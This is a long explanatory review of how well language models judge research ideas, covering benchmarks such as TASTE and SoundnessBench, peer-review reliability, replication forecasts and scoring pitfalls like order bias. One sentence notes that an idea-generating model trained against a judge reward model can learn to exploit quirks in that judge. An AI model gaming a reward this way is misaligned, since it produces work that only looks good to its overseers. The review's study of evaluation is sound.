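# How well AI models judge the quality and promise of research ideas

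## What judging a research idea means and how it is scored

Research taste is the ability to tell, before anyone has done the work, which questions and methods are worth pursuing. Scientists use it to choose projects, and funders use it to choose among applications. Researchers have recently begun to test whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have this ability. In these tests, a model may rank research proposals, predict which of two methods will do better in an experiment, or grade a finished paper as a reviewer would. A model in any of these roles is called a model judge, and the answer that the testers treat as correct is called the reference label.

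Definitions of taste differ between tests. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) includes picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results in its definition, but measures only the last two. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines taste in terms of expected citations.

Judging research ideas has become a practical problem because models now produce ideas faster than anyone can test them. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals. Suppose testing each proposal took 40 hours on one high-end AI chip, the budget Jaffe and Sherburn allow for one attempt at one of their research tasks. Testing them all would take a single chip about 410 years. A company with thousands of chips could do it, at some expense, but a university group could not. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn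 scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, see the bottleneck in science moving from producing ideas to evaluating them. Bad filtering also does more harm when research is automated, since a system that runs its own experiments will run the flawed ones along with the good ones.

### What "a good idea" can mean

In an invented proposal, a student suspects that language models solve more school arithmetic problems if they first retell each problem as a fairy tale. She plans to run one model on 1,000 problems from a public test, once with the retelling and once without, and compare the scores.

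The idea is probably novel, and it is certainly feasible, since testing it would take an afternoon and a few dollars. But its method is unsound. The fairy-tale version has the model write several hundred extra words before it answers, and extra writing often helps by itself, so a higher score would not show that the fairy tale helped. She can fix this by adding a third condition in which the model restates the problem at equal length in plain prose. That would make the study sound, but the idea would still be unlikely to work, because the fairy tale will very likely do no better than the plain restatement. Even if it did work, it would not matter much, because strong models already get nearly all school arithmetic right. A plan to halve diagnostic errors in twenty hospitals would matter a great deal, but she could not carry it out.

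A judge can be right about one quality of a research idea and wrong about another, so a test needs a clear definition of the quality it measures. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually explicit one: a proposal is sound if its planned experiments can adequately test its hypothesis, regardless of whether the idea is new or the hypothesis turns out to be true.

Expert ratings of real ideas also differ by criterion, and they can change once the ideas are carried out. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited over 100 language processing researchers to write ideas and review them blind. The reviewers found the model-written ideas more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible. In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out both kinds of idea. Beforehand, reviewers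 had rated the model's ideas as more likely to be effective, 6.00 against 4.83. Afterwards the model's ideas scored 4.13 and the experts' 4.78, according to figures collected in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). The final gap is too small to be statistically reliable, but the drop in the model's scores is large.

Zhong and colleagues asked eleven blinded reviewers to score proposals and published papers on a scale from 0 to 100. Proposals from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the human papers on contribution (64 against 54) and soundness (51 against 50), but lower on feasibility (67 against 75) and expected success (62 against 71). That comparison includes only sixteen proposals from the model. The evidence is firmer across all six models, whose proposals scored 4 points lower than the human papers on presentation and 20 points lower on expected success.

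### Where the reference labels come from

Expert preference is the most direct source of labels. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten AI safety researchers to score proposals from 1 to 5 and kept 92 pairs in which a confident rater had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Such a label records which proposal an informed reader preferred, which may be the wrong one, since nobody ran the projects. A judge's score on these labels should be compared with the human agreement rate, which is how often an expert whose opinion did not go into the label picks the same item. Baig and colleagues put this rate at 77% on the 92 pairs, so a judge that scored 100% would match the chosen raters more closely than other experts do.

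Scoring an idea by its experimental results leaves less room for dispute. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) took pairs of methods compared within a single paper and labelled as the winner whichever did better on more of that paper's benchmarks, the field's standard tests. It excluded ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. This label doesn't measure whether the problem was worth studying. It also covers only ideas that someone carried out and published, and those researchers may have tested competing methods less carefully than their own.

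Citation counts and journal ranks are available for large numbers of papers. Tong and colleagues built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period and treated the clearly more cited paper in each pair as the better one. But citations also favor famous authors, visible laboratories and prestigious venues, and they take years to accumulate, as Trehan and Chopra (2026) point out in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*. Gong and colleagues share this objection and instead use the rank of the journal that published the work, arguing that it records the decision of the field's gatekeepers. They call journal rank a proxy for quality, and it can be wrong, because a weak paper accepted by a top journal counts as exceptional.

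An acceptance decision combines reviewers' views of novelty, writing and importance into a single yes or no. For this reason, Ho and colleagues instead use the separate soundness scores that reviewers gave to submissions at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, after discarding middling scores and papers on which reviewers disagreed. Those reviewers had read the full paper, including the results, while the model judge sees only the plan. To get labels based on the plan alone, twelve machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the 1,099 proposals. The models approved an average of 74.0% of the proposals that were unsound according to the ICLR labels, and 64.8% of those that were unsound according to the researchers' labels on the smaller set. The models were the same in both cases, so the nine-point difference in error rate comes from the change in labels and sample.

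### What a judge may already have seen

Most of these labels come from published work, so a language model may have read the answers in its training data. This problem is called contamination, and it means a high score may reflect recall rather than foresight. To avoid it, Wen and colleagues made sure that at least one idea in every test pair appeared after 1 June 2024, their main model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends). Jaffe and Sherburn wrote new tasks and keep them secret. Testing on recent publications does not rule out contamination. Gong and colleagues used only articles published after June 2025, but they point out that AI companies do not disclose their full training data, and a social-science paper can circulate as a draft long before a journal publishes it.

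Researchers compare two kinds of judge. The first is a frontier model, one of the most capable general models available at the time of a study, which they usually test without further training. Other judges are fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples of one task. Wen and colleagues trained theirs on 6,000 older pairs of ideas with known winners. Reinforcement learning instead scores the answers a model produces and shifts the model towards those that score well. Tong and colleagues gave a reward of 1 when their judge picked the more cited paper and 0 when it did not.

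When a task has no checkable answer, a reward model can score another model's outputs, and those scores serve as the reward in training. Tong and colleagues used their finished judge this way to train a second model that proposes ideas. The second model can then learn to exploit any quirk in the judge.

### The scores

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the item that the reference label marks as better. Random guessing gives 50% on average.

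Sorting ideas into four tiers is harder than picking the better of two. Gong and colleagues had judges sort 120 management-research pitches, 30 from each of four tiers of journal, into exceptional, strong, fair and limited. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy, and so does putting every pitch in the same tier. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this, putting 87% of the pitches in one tier. Only an exact match counts, so placing an exceptional pitch one tier too low is scored the same as placing it three tiers too low. A model can score very differently on the two kinds of accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 38.8% when sorting the management pitches into tiers and 77.3% when picking the better of two.

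Overall accuracy can also mislead when the groups differ in size. Of the proposals Ho and colleagues collected, 641 count as sound and 458 as unsound. LLaMA-3.3-70B approved 99.4% of the sound proposals and 98.0% of the unsound ones, so its overall accuracy was about 59%, within a percentage point of what it would have scored by approving everything. Ho and colleagues report accuracy for each group separately, and by that measure the model caught 2% of the unsound proposals.

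Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order). If experts rank five ideas 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a judge ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences in rank sum to 4, and the usual formula for rank correlation gives 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. Adding two points to every score a judge gives doesn't change the correlation, so a judge can correlate highly with experts and still be far too lenient.

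Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance. If two reviewers each accept 80 of 100 papers at random, they will agree on 68 on average (64 joint acceptances and 4 joint rejections). If they actually agree on 76, kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, (76 − 68)/(100 − 68) = 0.25. Gong and colleagues cite a pooled kappa of 0.17 for journal reviewers across 48 studies.

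Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a judge gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets six right, then gives thirty at 60% and gets eighteen right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.30 for the first group and zero for the second. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps weighted by group size, here 0.075. Gong and colleagues found an error of 0.092 for their best-calibrated fine-tuned model and 0.626 for GPT-5.5, which was right about 32% of the time. If GPT-5.5 was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence was roughly 95%.

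### Asking twice with the order reversed

Judges that compare two texts often favour whichever comes first. In the 2026 results of *PRIMEAPE*, a test of model judges on general writing, judges kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons when the order was swapped. *OSCAR* (2026) describes a judge that chose the first text more than 99% of the time. Order-swap scoring guards against this by asking the judge about each pair in both orders and counting the pair as right only if the judge picks the correct item both times.

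Suppose the reference label prefers idea X to idea Y, and a judge sees the pair in both orders and scores only if it picks X both times. A judge that flips a coin each time scores on 25% of pairs. A judge with a fixed but irrelevant rule, such as picking the title that comes first in the alphabet, gives the same answer both times and scores on half the pairs. A judge that always picks the first item shown chooses X once and Y once, so it scores 0%. Averaging over the two orders would give all three 50% and hide these differences. It would also hide such differences between judges that can identify the preferred idea in some pairs.

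| How the judge answers | Average over the two orders | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin each time | 50% | 25% |
| Follows a fixed, irrelevant rule | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first item | 50% | 0% |
| Knows 40% of pairs, flips coins on the rest | 70% | 55% |
| Knows 40% of pairs, follows a fixed rule on the rest | 70% | 70% |
| Knows 40% of pairs, picks the first item on the rest | 70% | 40% |

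The two columns differ by exactly half the share of pairs on which the judge changes its verdict, so converting one into the other requires knowing that share.

Under this rule, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model, scored 5.3% on the citation pairs of Tong and colleagues, most likely because it kept naming the same position. The rule also complicates Wen and colleagues' conclusion that models without fine-tuning predict experiments no better than random guessing. GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% under order-swap scoring, where a guesser that sticks to its choice when the order is swapped averages 50% and one that flips a coin each time averages 25%. If GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on a fifth of the pairs, it was right about 62% of the time in any single order.

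Trehan and Chopra account for the effect of presentation order by reporting three shares. They asked eight models which of two research directions a project should take next, one of them recommended by the project's authors. They counted how often a model chose the authors' direction in both orders, the alternative in both orders, or a different one each time. Comparing the first two shares is a fairer test than any fixed baseline, because a judge with no skill should choose the alternative in both orders as often as it chooses the authors' direction in both orders, even if it favors the option in one position. All eight models chose the authors' direction in both orders more often than the alternative. The lowest share for the authors' direction was 45.0%, and the highest for the alternative was 36.2%. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) also lists order-sensitive verdicts on research ideas separately,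 as comparisons the judge cannot resolve.

Similar scores from different papers can therefore mean different things. Fable 5, the best model that Baig and colleagues tested, scored 60% as an average over both orders, where chance is 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.7% on the benchmark in *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which counts a pair only if the model answers correctly in both orders. Its average over both orders must be higher, by half the share of pairs on which its verdict changed. Human scores are also hard to compare with these, because people seldom judge a pair twice. Ten volunteers in the study by Trehan and Chopra saw each pair in one order and chose the authors' direction 61.1% of the time, but Trehan and Chopra decline to compare this with the models' scores. If it had seen each pair only once, the model at 45.0% would have scored between 51% and 59%.

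## How reliably human experts judge research ideas

Most tests of model judges either use human opinion as the reference label or compare the model with experts, so their results depend on how well experts agree with each other and how often they turn out to be right. Most of the evidence on expert judgment comes from peer review of finished papers, where reviewers can read the results. Judging a proposal that has no results yet is unlikely to be easier.

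### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, sent about a tenth of their 1,678 submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees reached opposite decisions on 43 of the 166 papers that both reviewed, or 26%. Most of the agreement was on rejections. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but they had only 22 in common. Two committees accepting papers at random at the same rates would have shared about 11.

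Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, repeated the experiment at the 2021 conference with 882 papers, without telling the committees that each paper had a duplicate. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%, compared with 35.1% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. Kappa was about 0.34, almost the same as in 2014, and again about half of the accepted papers would have changed in a rerun. If the 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews are excluded, rather than counted as agreements, the disagreement rate rises to 26.6%. Some authors also put more effort into answering the friendlier committee, which may have skewed the result.

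Many of these splits were close calls. Afterwards the organisers showed the other committee's reviews to the area chairs, who recommend decisions. In 48% of the responses the chairs called the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right.

Relative to chance, the two committees agreed far less on which papers were best than on which to accept. One picked 29 papers for a talk or a "spotlight" and the other picked 25, and they had 3 in common. This matters for research taste because someone choosing among many ideas wants to find the top few, and reliably identifying the top 25% doesn't help much with that.

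Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimated the same disagreement for ICLR without duplicating any reviews. Huang fitted a model that splits each public review score into the paper's quality and the reviewer's noise, then simulated two committees for every paper. The estimates for 2017 to 2025 range from 20% to 25%, with no clear trend even though submissions grew about 24-fold. They are probably too low, because when Huang checked the method against the 2021 experiment, it gave 21.9% and the real figure was 26.6%.

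Even perfect agreement would not show that the committees were right. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that both accepted the papers with the most references would be consistent but wrong. They therefore compared review scores with citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05). Among 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers identified poor papers well but were bad at identifying good ones. I would put less weight on the 0.05 than they do, partly because accepted papers all have high scores, and a narrow range of scores shrinks any correlation. Still, the most cited rejected paper received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

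### Agreement between individual reviewers

A committee averages out some of its members' noise, so single reviewers should agree less than committees do. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 journal manuscripts. It is the source of the kappa of 0.17 that Gong and colleagues cite, which has a confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.21. Studies that reported correlations between ratings gave an average reliability of 0.34, so about a third of the variation in ratings reflected differences between manuscripts that reviewers agreed on, and the rest came from the reviewers. Larger studies found less agreement, and Bornmann and colleagues regard the studies with high agreement as less credible.

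Not everyone accepts kappa as the right measure. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, an analysis of a German medical journal, compares the usual kappa with an alternative version and argues that peer review is more reliable than its reputation suggests. The objection is partly justified, because the same kappa can correspond to different rates of raw agreement, depending on how often reviewers use each verdict. Two reviewers who each recommend half of all manuscripts reach a kappa of 0.17 by agreeing on 58.5% of them, while two who each recommend 90% have to agree on about 85% to reach the same kappa.

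But a low kappa can also reflect poor agreement. *Editorial Peer Reviewers' Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* covers 2,264 manuscripts at an American journal, where reviewers recommended rejection in 28% of reviews and kappa was 0.11. Reviewers therefore agreed on roughly 64% of manuscripts, compared with the 60% expected by chance. The German analysis used a more generous measure of agreement, but it found no association between reviewers' recommendations and later citations.

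Grant reviewers face a task closer to judging ideas, since they read a plan before anyone has carried it out, but they disagree too. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) analyzes 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund and describes differing ratings of the same proposal as one of the most important weaknesses of peer review. It is difficult to study whether high-scoring proposals go on to produce better research, because funders mostly pay for the proposals that scored well. The low-scoring ones either never happen or happen with other money and in another form. A comparison among funded projects therefore covers only the top of the scale, the same problem Cortes and Lawrence had with accepted papers.

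### Asking the same person twice

Reviewers may disagree because their tastes differ or because each reviewer's own judgments vary from day to day. Researchers at Duke University separated these causes by asking 63 scientists from six departments to rate research ideas in two rounds, for 7,938 ratings in all. Each scientist rated seven ideas per round. Six were AI-generated and came from the same pool of 100 in both rounds, so some could appear twice. The seventh, from a published paper, stayed the same in both rounds as a fixed point of comparison.

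Scores for the unchanged idea rose by an average of 0.44 on a ten-point scale, though whether that rise is statistically reliable depends on how one treats outliers. The evidence that individuals agreed with their own earlier scores is stronger. Test-retest reliability, which is 1 when everyone repeats their scores exactly, was between 0.59 and 0.74 for overall quality. The scientists may have remembered some of their first answers, which would make them look more consistent than they are. The importance they gave to criteria such as originality and clarity did not change detectably.

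People seem to agree with their own earlier judgments more than reviewers agree with each other (0.34 in the pooled journal studies). The two kinds of agreement were measured on different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a good part of the disagreement between experts comes from stable differences of opinion.

The Duke team also showed how a developer can mistake drift for progress. They tuned a model judge to the scientists' first-round ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for round two. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first batch, but the unchanged idea had gained more than that over the same period. Once the team corrected for each person's drift, no gain remained.

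### Forecasting which findings replicate

Opinions about the quality of research can't be checked against a correct answer. Researchers can test a narrower judgment by asking people to forecast whether a published study will replicate, meaning that other researchers will get the same result when they run it again on new data. They can then rerun the study to check the forecasts.

The largest such effort is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports SCORE's attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. About half of the papers (49%) replicated, so a forecaster who predicted that none would replicate would have been right about half the time. The effects in the new studies were on average less than half as large as in the originals.

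*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody et al., 2026) collected human forecasts in two ways. Some people traded in prediction markets, where an asset's value depended on whether a study replicated and its price served as the group's estimated probability. Others discussed each claim in structured groups. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the markets were right 78% of the time and the groups 76%. These figures use each method's best-performing metric, so they somewhat overstate the forecasters' accuracy. None of the three automated systems built for the same programme was consistently effective.

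Some of this skill may not depend on expertise. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a psychology doctorate predicted whether 27 prominent findings would replicate and were right 59% of the time. Accuracy was 67% when the experimenters also told them how strong the original evidence was. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims*, Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023) had structured groups of experts and novices judge claims from the pandemic, and concluded that some findings may not need an expert to assess them.

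The jump from 59% to 67% is a reason for caution in applying these results to research ideas. People forecasting a replication can use the original study's sample and statistics, which are informative, but an untested idea has no such data. The 59% figure better reflects the situation of someone judging untested ideas, though the participants in that study were not experts.

### Whether pooled judgement can serve as a label

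On a sceptical reading of these results, if half of a conference's accepted papers depend on which committee read them, acceptance is a poor measure of quality, and a model that fails to reproduce the decision may still have judged the paper correctly. Asking a paper's co-authors doesn't settle its quality either. In a companion survey that Beygelzimer and colleagues describe, co-authors who ranked their joint submissions disagreed about the relative merit of two papers about a third of the time.

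Gong and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a field's journals, which combine thousands of reviewers' judgements over decades, sort work into consistent tiers, even though they accept that individual reviewers agree barely more than chance. Their own study partly supports this. By majority vote, a panel of 48 management editors and board members placed 41.6% of research pitches in the correct one of four tiers, compared with 25% expected by chance.

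Pooling reviewers' judgements improves accuracy, up to a point. If each reviewer picks the better of two papers 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of 11 reviewers will be right about 75% of the time, and a vote of 25 about 85%. But voting only cancels errors that differ between reviewers. If most reviewers distrust unfamiliar methods, adding more reviewers won't remove that bias. Consistent journal tiers could therefore reflect shared good judgement or shared prejudice. Cortes and Lawrence even see some value in inconsistency, since a paper that faces a prejudiced committee one year may face a different one the next.

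I think the replication forecasts are the best evidence for pooling expert judgments, because they are checked against replication results rather than opinions, and groups got about three quarters right. There is much less evidence that pooled judgments can identify important work. Conference scores gave some indication of which rejected papers would go uncited, but almost none of which accepted papers would matter. Pooled labels are therefore more believable for separating weak work from strong work than for ranking the strong work.

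### How disagreement limits what a test can show

Noisy labels limit measured accuracy. Suppose one idea in every pair is better, and two experts each pick it independently with probability *q*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is *A* = *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Solving for *q* gives (1 + √(2*A* − 1))/2. If one expert's choice is the reference label, a perfect judge matches it only when the expert is right, so its expected score is *q*. A judge that is right with probability *a*, and whose errors are independent of the expert's, has an expected score of *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*).

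| Two experts agree on | A perfect judge scores | A judge that is right on 70% of pairs scores |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of pairs | 72% | 59% |
| 67% of pairs | 79% | 62% |
| 80% of pairs | 89% | 65% |
| 90% of pairs | 95% | 68% |

The 67% row roughly describes the co-authors. A model that matched one co-author's ranking 67% of the time would do as well as the other co-author, and the highest achievable score would be 79%.

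Noise also makes it harder to tell a decent judge from a guesser. Baig and colleagues' test of safety proposals has 92 pairs, and on 92 pairs the standard error of a guesser's score is about 5 points. If experts agreed on only 60% of them, a judge that was truly right 70% of the time would be expected to score 59%, less than two standard errors above guessing. (Their experts agree more than that.)

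Testers can raise the highest score a judge can reach by combining several raters' judgments. In the co-authors' case, using the majority judgment of three independent raters as the label would raise a perfect judge's score from 79% to about 88%. Testers can also drop the pairs or papers on which raters were unsure, as Baig and colleagues and Ho and colleagues did. This makes the labels more reliable but the test easier, so a judge that does well on it may still be useless for close calls.

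This assumes that the judge and the raters make unrelated mistakes. A model trained on reviewers' decisions may well pick up their habits, such as favoring polished writing, and will then match their labels even where the labels are wrong. It can score above the ceiling in the table without being any better at finding good ideas.

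## Ranking AI safety research proposals by expert preference

Safety research often has no agreed measure of success, so expert opinion is usually the only standard for judging a proposed project. Baig and colleagues built TASTE (AI Safety Taste Evaluation), published by Anthropic in August 2026, to measure how well models match that opinion. The model is given two proposals and tested on whether it picks the one that an experienced safety researcher preferred. TASTE is separate from TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's test of experimental design, and from Taste-Bench, the benchmark in *The Tasteful Agent*.

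### Writing the proposals

Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, where one or two people spend four months on a safety project. The proposals came from full-time researchers at Anthropic, the non-profit Redwood Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and inferred a question that might have led to it. Baig and colleagues then added some questions of their own and discarded weak ones, leaving 45. One question was what research would help when defenses against prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack an AI system) score well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks.

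Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. An automated grader, also Opus 4.6, kept the best proposal in each batch of four, which left 20. Baig and colleagues scored these by how closely they resembled the nearest human-written proposal. An AI agent, with some human guidance, chose three that scored well and differed from each other. After an automated polish, the set had 135 proposals of under 300 words each.

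### Collecting the experts' preferences

The raters were ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience, recruited from the MATS fellowship and Constellation, an independent research center. Four of them scored each question's three proposals from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a typical language-model idea, a 3 meant something a research fellow might pitch, and a 5 meant the level of a full-time safety researcher. The raters also marked their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Their instructions were to judge the idea itself and not how well it answered the question. Only 20 of the 1,071 overall scores were fives.

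Four raters scored each question. They first worked alone, with 90 minutes for every five questions. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements for an hour per five questions, and revised their scores. This let Baig and colleagues compare each rater's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not influenced that rater.

Before discussion, raters agreed with the other pair on 53% of comparisons, which is about chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68% for raters who reported strong confidence. Agreement was 49% with discussion but no confidence filter, and 59% with the filter but no discussion. Averaging the solo scores of two discussion partners gave 57%, so discussion seems to have done more than cancel out random errors.

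The 68% comes from only 65 comparisons, though, and is about one standard error above the 59%. In a breakdown by person, one rater supplied 30 of the 58 strong-confidence preferences, and for that rater the whole procedure raised agreement only from 59% to 62%. The combined procedure probably helps, but there is too little data to show how much of the gain comes from discussion.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of them someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about relevant earlier work, which a conversation can fix. The two most common kinds are harder to settle, because the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalize (23%), or weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently (21%).

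### From scores to 92 pairs

The benchmark includes a pair of proposals if one rater had strong confidence in both scores after discussion and those scores were at least two points apart. Requiring the two-point gap raised agreement on proposals for the same question from 68% to 83%, but the higher figure is based on only 18 comparisons. To get more pairs, Baig and colleagues also compared proposals written for different questions, which is possible because every score uses the same scale.

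This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Baig and colleagues therefore limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs built from 50 proposals. The two proposals answer the same question in 18 of these pairs and different questions in the other 74.

The usual way to measure human agreement is to find another researcher who scored both proposals in a pair and see which one that person preferred. Baig and colleagues report 83% agreement by this method, but it covers only 50 of the 92 proposal pairs, because often nobody outside the original rater's discussion pair had scored both proposals.

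To cover more pairs, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal at random from the other discussion pair for that question and counted the higher-scoring proposal as preferred. Agreement was 77% on 85 pairs, after dropping seven ties. The two scores could come from different people, which adds noise because some raters are harsher than others. If a strict rater gives the better proposal a 2 and a generous one gives the weaker proposal a 3, the weaker one counts as preferred, even if both raters would have ranked the two correctly. The researchers therefore think that 77% slightly understates agreement. The results could also differ partly because the methods covered different pairs.

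The 77% may also be too high, because Baig and colleagues checked their filters by measuring how much each one raised agreement, then reported agreement on the filtered data. The figure also depends on a few popular proposals. Without the four that reached the ten-pair limit, 52 pairs remain and human agreement is about 70%.

### How the models did

In TASTE, a model estimates the probability that the first proposal in a pair got the higher score. It does this four times per pair, with the proposals in both orders and with the original questions shown and hidden. Baig and colleagues average the four probabilities into a single verdict. They also tell the model to predict the preference of the particular rater who supplied the label, although in the main test it has no examples of that person's opinions.

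Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed at 59% and xAI's Grok 4.5 at 58%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro came last at 41%. The interval around each score is about 10 points either way, so only Fable 5 was above chance, and only narrowly. Its lead over Kimi K3 is about one pair. General ability helped little. Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, both below the small and older Haiku 4.5 at 56%.

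The 19 models' scores on the 92 pairs look much like the results of random guessing. The models averaged 52%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points. Nineteen random guessers would average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points, and the best of them would score about 60%. The comparison is rough because the models judged the same pairs and share some tendencies. The scores alone therefore don't show that any of the models has skill.

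The better evidence for Fable 5 comes from changing its reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before answering. Its accuracy rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version of the test where the model scores one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both versions, so more thinking does not reliably improve accuracy across models.

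Baig and colleagues also varied what they told the models. The rubric is the set of scoring instructions the human raters received, and the examples are the raters' scores and comments on other questions. In the last column, the model saw the rubric but gave its own opinion instead of predicting a rater's.

| Model | No rubric | Rubric (main test) | Rubric and examples | Rubric, own opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
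| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 66% | 60% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 56% | 64% | 62% |
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 53% | 55% |
| Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 41% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 54% | 47% |

The rubric, which described what the raters were looking for, helped most models. The examples had mixed effects. Models often used them to pick up crude rules, such as which techniques a certain rater liked. In its explanation, one model described a rater as a conservative scorer who marks down ideas that rely on synthetic data. Baig and colleagues therefore left the examples out of the main test.

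The ranking of models depends heavily on the prompt. Asking for the model's own opinion raises Opus 5's score from 51% to 62%, ahead of Fable 5, and when the prompt includes examples, Kimi K3 leads at 66%. With 92 pairs, much of this change may be noise. The main table is therefore not a reliable ranking of models by research taste.

### Where the models go wrong

The first failure is sensitivity to the order of the proposals. When Baig and colleagues swapped the two proposals, Qwen3.7-Max changed its stated probability by 25 percentage points on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 24. Some of this is randomness, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's probability changed by 19 points when it was asked the same question twice in the same order. Fable 5's changed by only 4 points in either case. Models that shifted more with order tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.46), even though averaging the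 two orders removes any simple preference for one position. Unsteady answers may therefore indicate that a model has no stable preference between the proposals.

The models' second failure is that they often favor the proposal that answers the question most directly, even though both they and the raters were told to ignore directness. For example, for the question about prompt-injection defenses that fail in deployment, a plan to build a harder benchmark is a direct answer. A plan to study why models obey injected instructions at all is a less direct answer but could be the better project.

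In 18 of the pairs, both proposals answer the same question. With the question shown, Fable 5 got 31% of these pairs right, compared with 69% of the pairs from different questions. Opus 5 got 22% of the same-question pairs right. On average, the models' explanations relied on fit to the question in 42% of same-question pairs and 5% of the others. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the accuracy of five leading models on the same-question pairs rose by an average of 17 percentage points.

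That gain raised their average to about 47%, still no better than guessing. Over-weighting the question explains why the models scored below chance on these pairs, but not why they can't identify the better proposal when the question is hidden. Hiding the question also lowered Fable 5's accuracy on different-question pairs from 69% to 61%.

Baig and colleagues cite the 69% as a reason to think future models could close the gap with humans. The gap is already small on those pairs, where the human figure is 76%. But there are only 74 such pairs, and the 69% is the highest figure in a table that splits 19 models' results four ways.

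Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more tractable and which was more novel, then compared the answers with the models' own overall preferences and the experts'. The models' answers on importance correlated with their own preferences at 0.56 to 0.83, but with the experts' at only 0.07 to 0.23. Their answers on novelty correlated with the experts' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, but with their own at close to zero. So the models could tell, to some extent, which ideas were new, and the experts tended to prefer those ideas, but the models gave novelty almost no weight when choosing.

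### Problems with the test

The 92 pairs contain much less information than 92 independent questions would. Four proposals appear in 40 of the pairs, so a model that misjudges one of them can lose ten pairs at once. The two scores in a pair must also differ by at least two points, so every pair includes a proposal that its rater scored 1, 4 or 5, and only about 14 of the 50 proposals received such a score. The true uncertainty is therefore more than 10 points either way. Without the four most common proposals, Haiku 4.5's score falls from 56% to 40%.

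The labels also depend on very few people. One rater supplied 38 of the 92 and another 27, while four of the ten supplied none. The other raters checked these labels, which partly guards against one person's unusual views. But all ten came from two closely connected programs, and another group of safety researchers might have different priorities. The raters also had at most four years in the field, and the top score on their scale describes people more senior than most of them.

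A model wrote the proposals, so TASTE measures how well a judge can sort one model's ideas. That task is realistic if safety research becomes automated, but the results may not apply to human proposals. The selection process may also have made the test unusually hard for models. If an Opus 4.6 grader has already discarded the proposals it rated as weak, the remaining differences in quality will tend to be ones that Opus 4.6 can't detect, and similar models may miss them too. On the 52 pairs without the four common proposals, Opus 4.6 scored 29%, about three standard errors below chance, and the 19 models averaged 44%. These scores fit that explanation, but the question bias could also have caused them.

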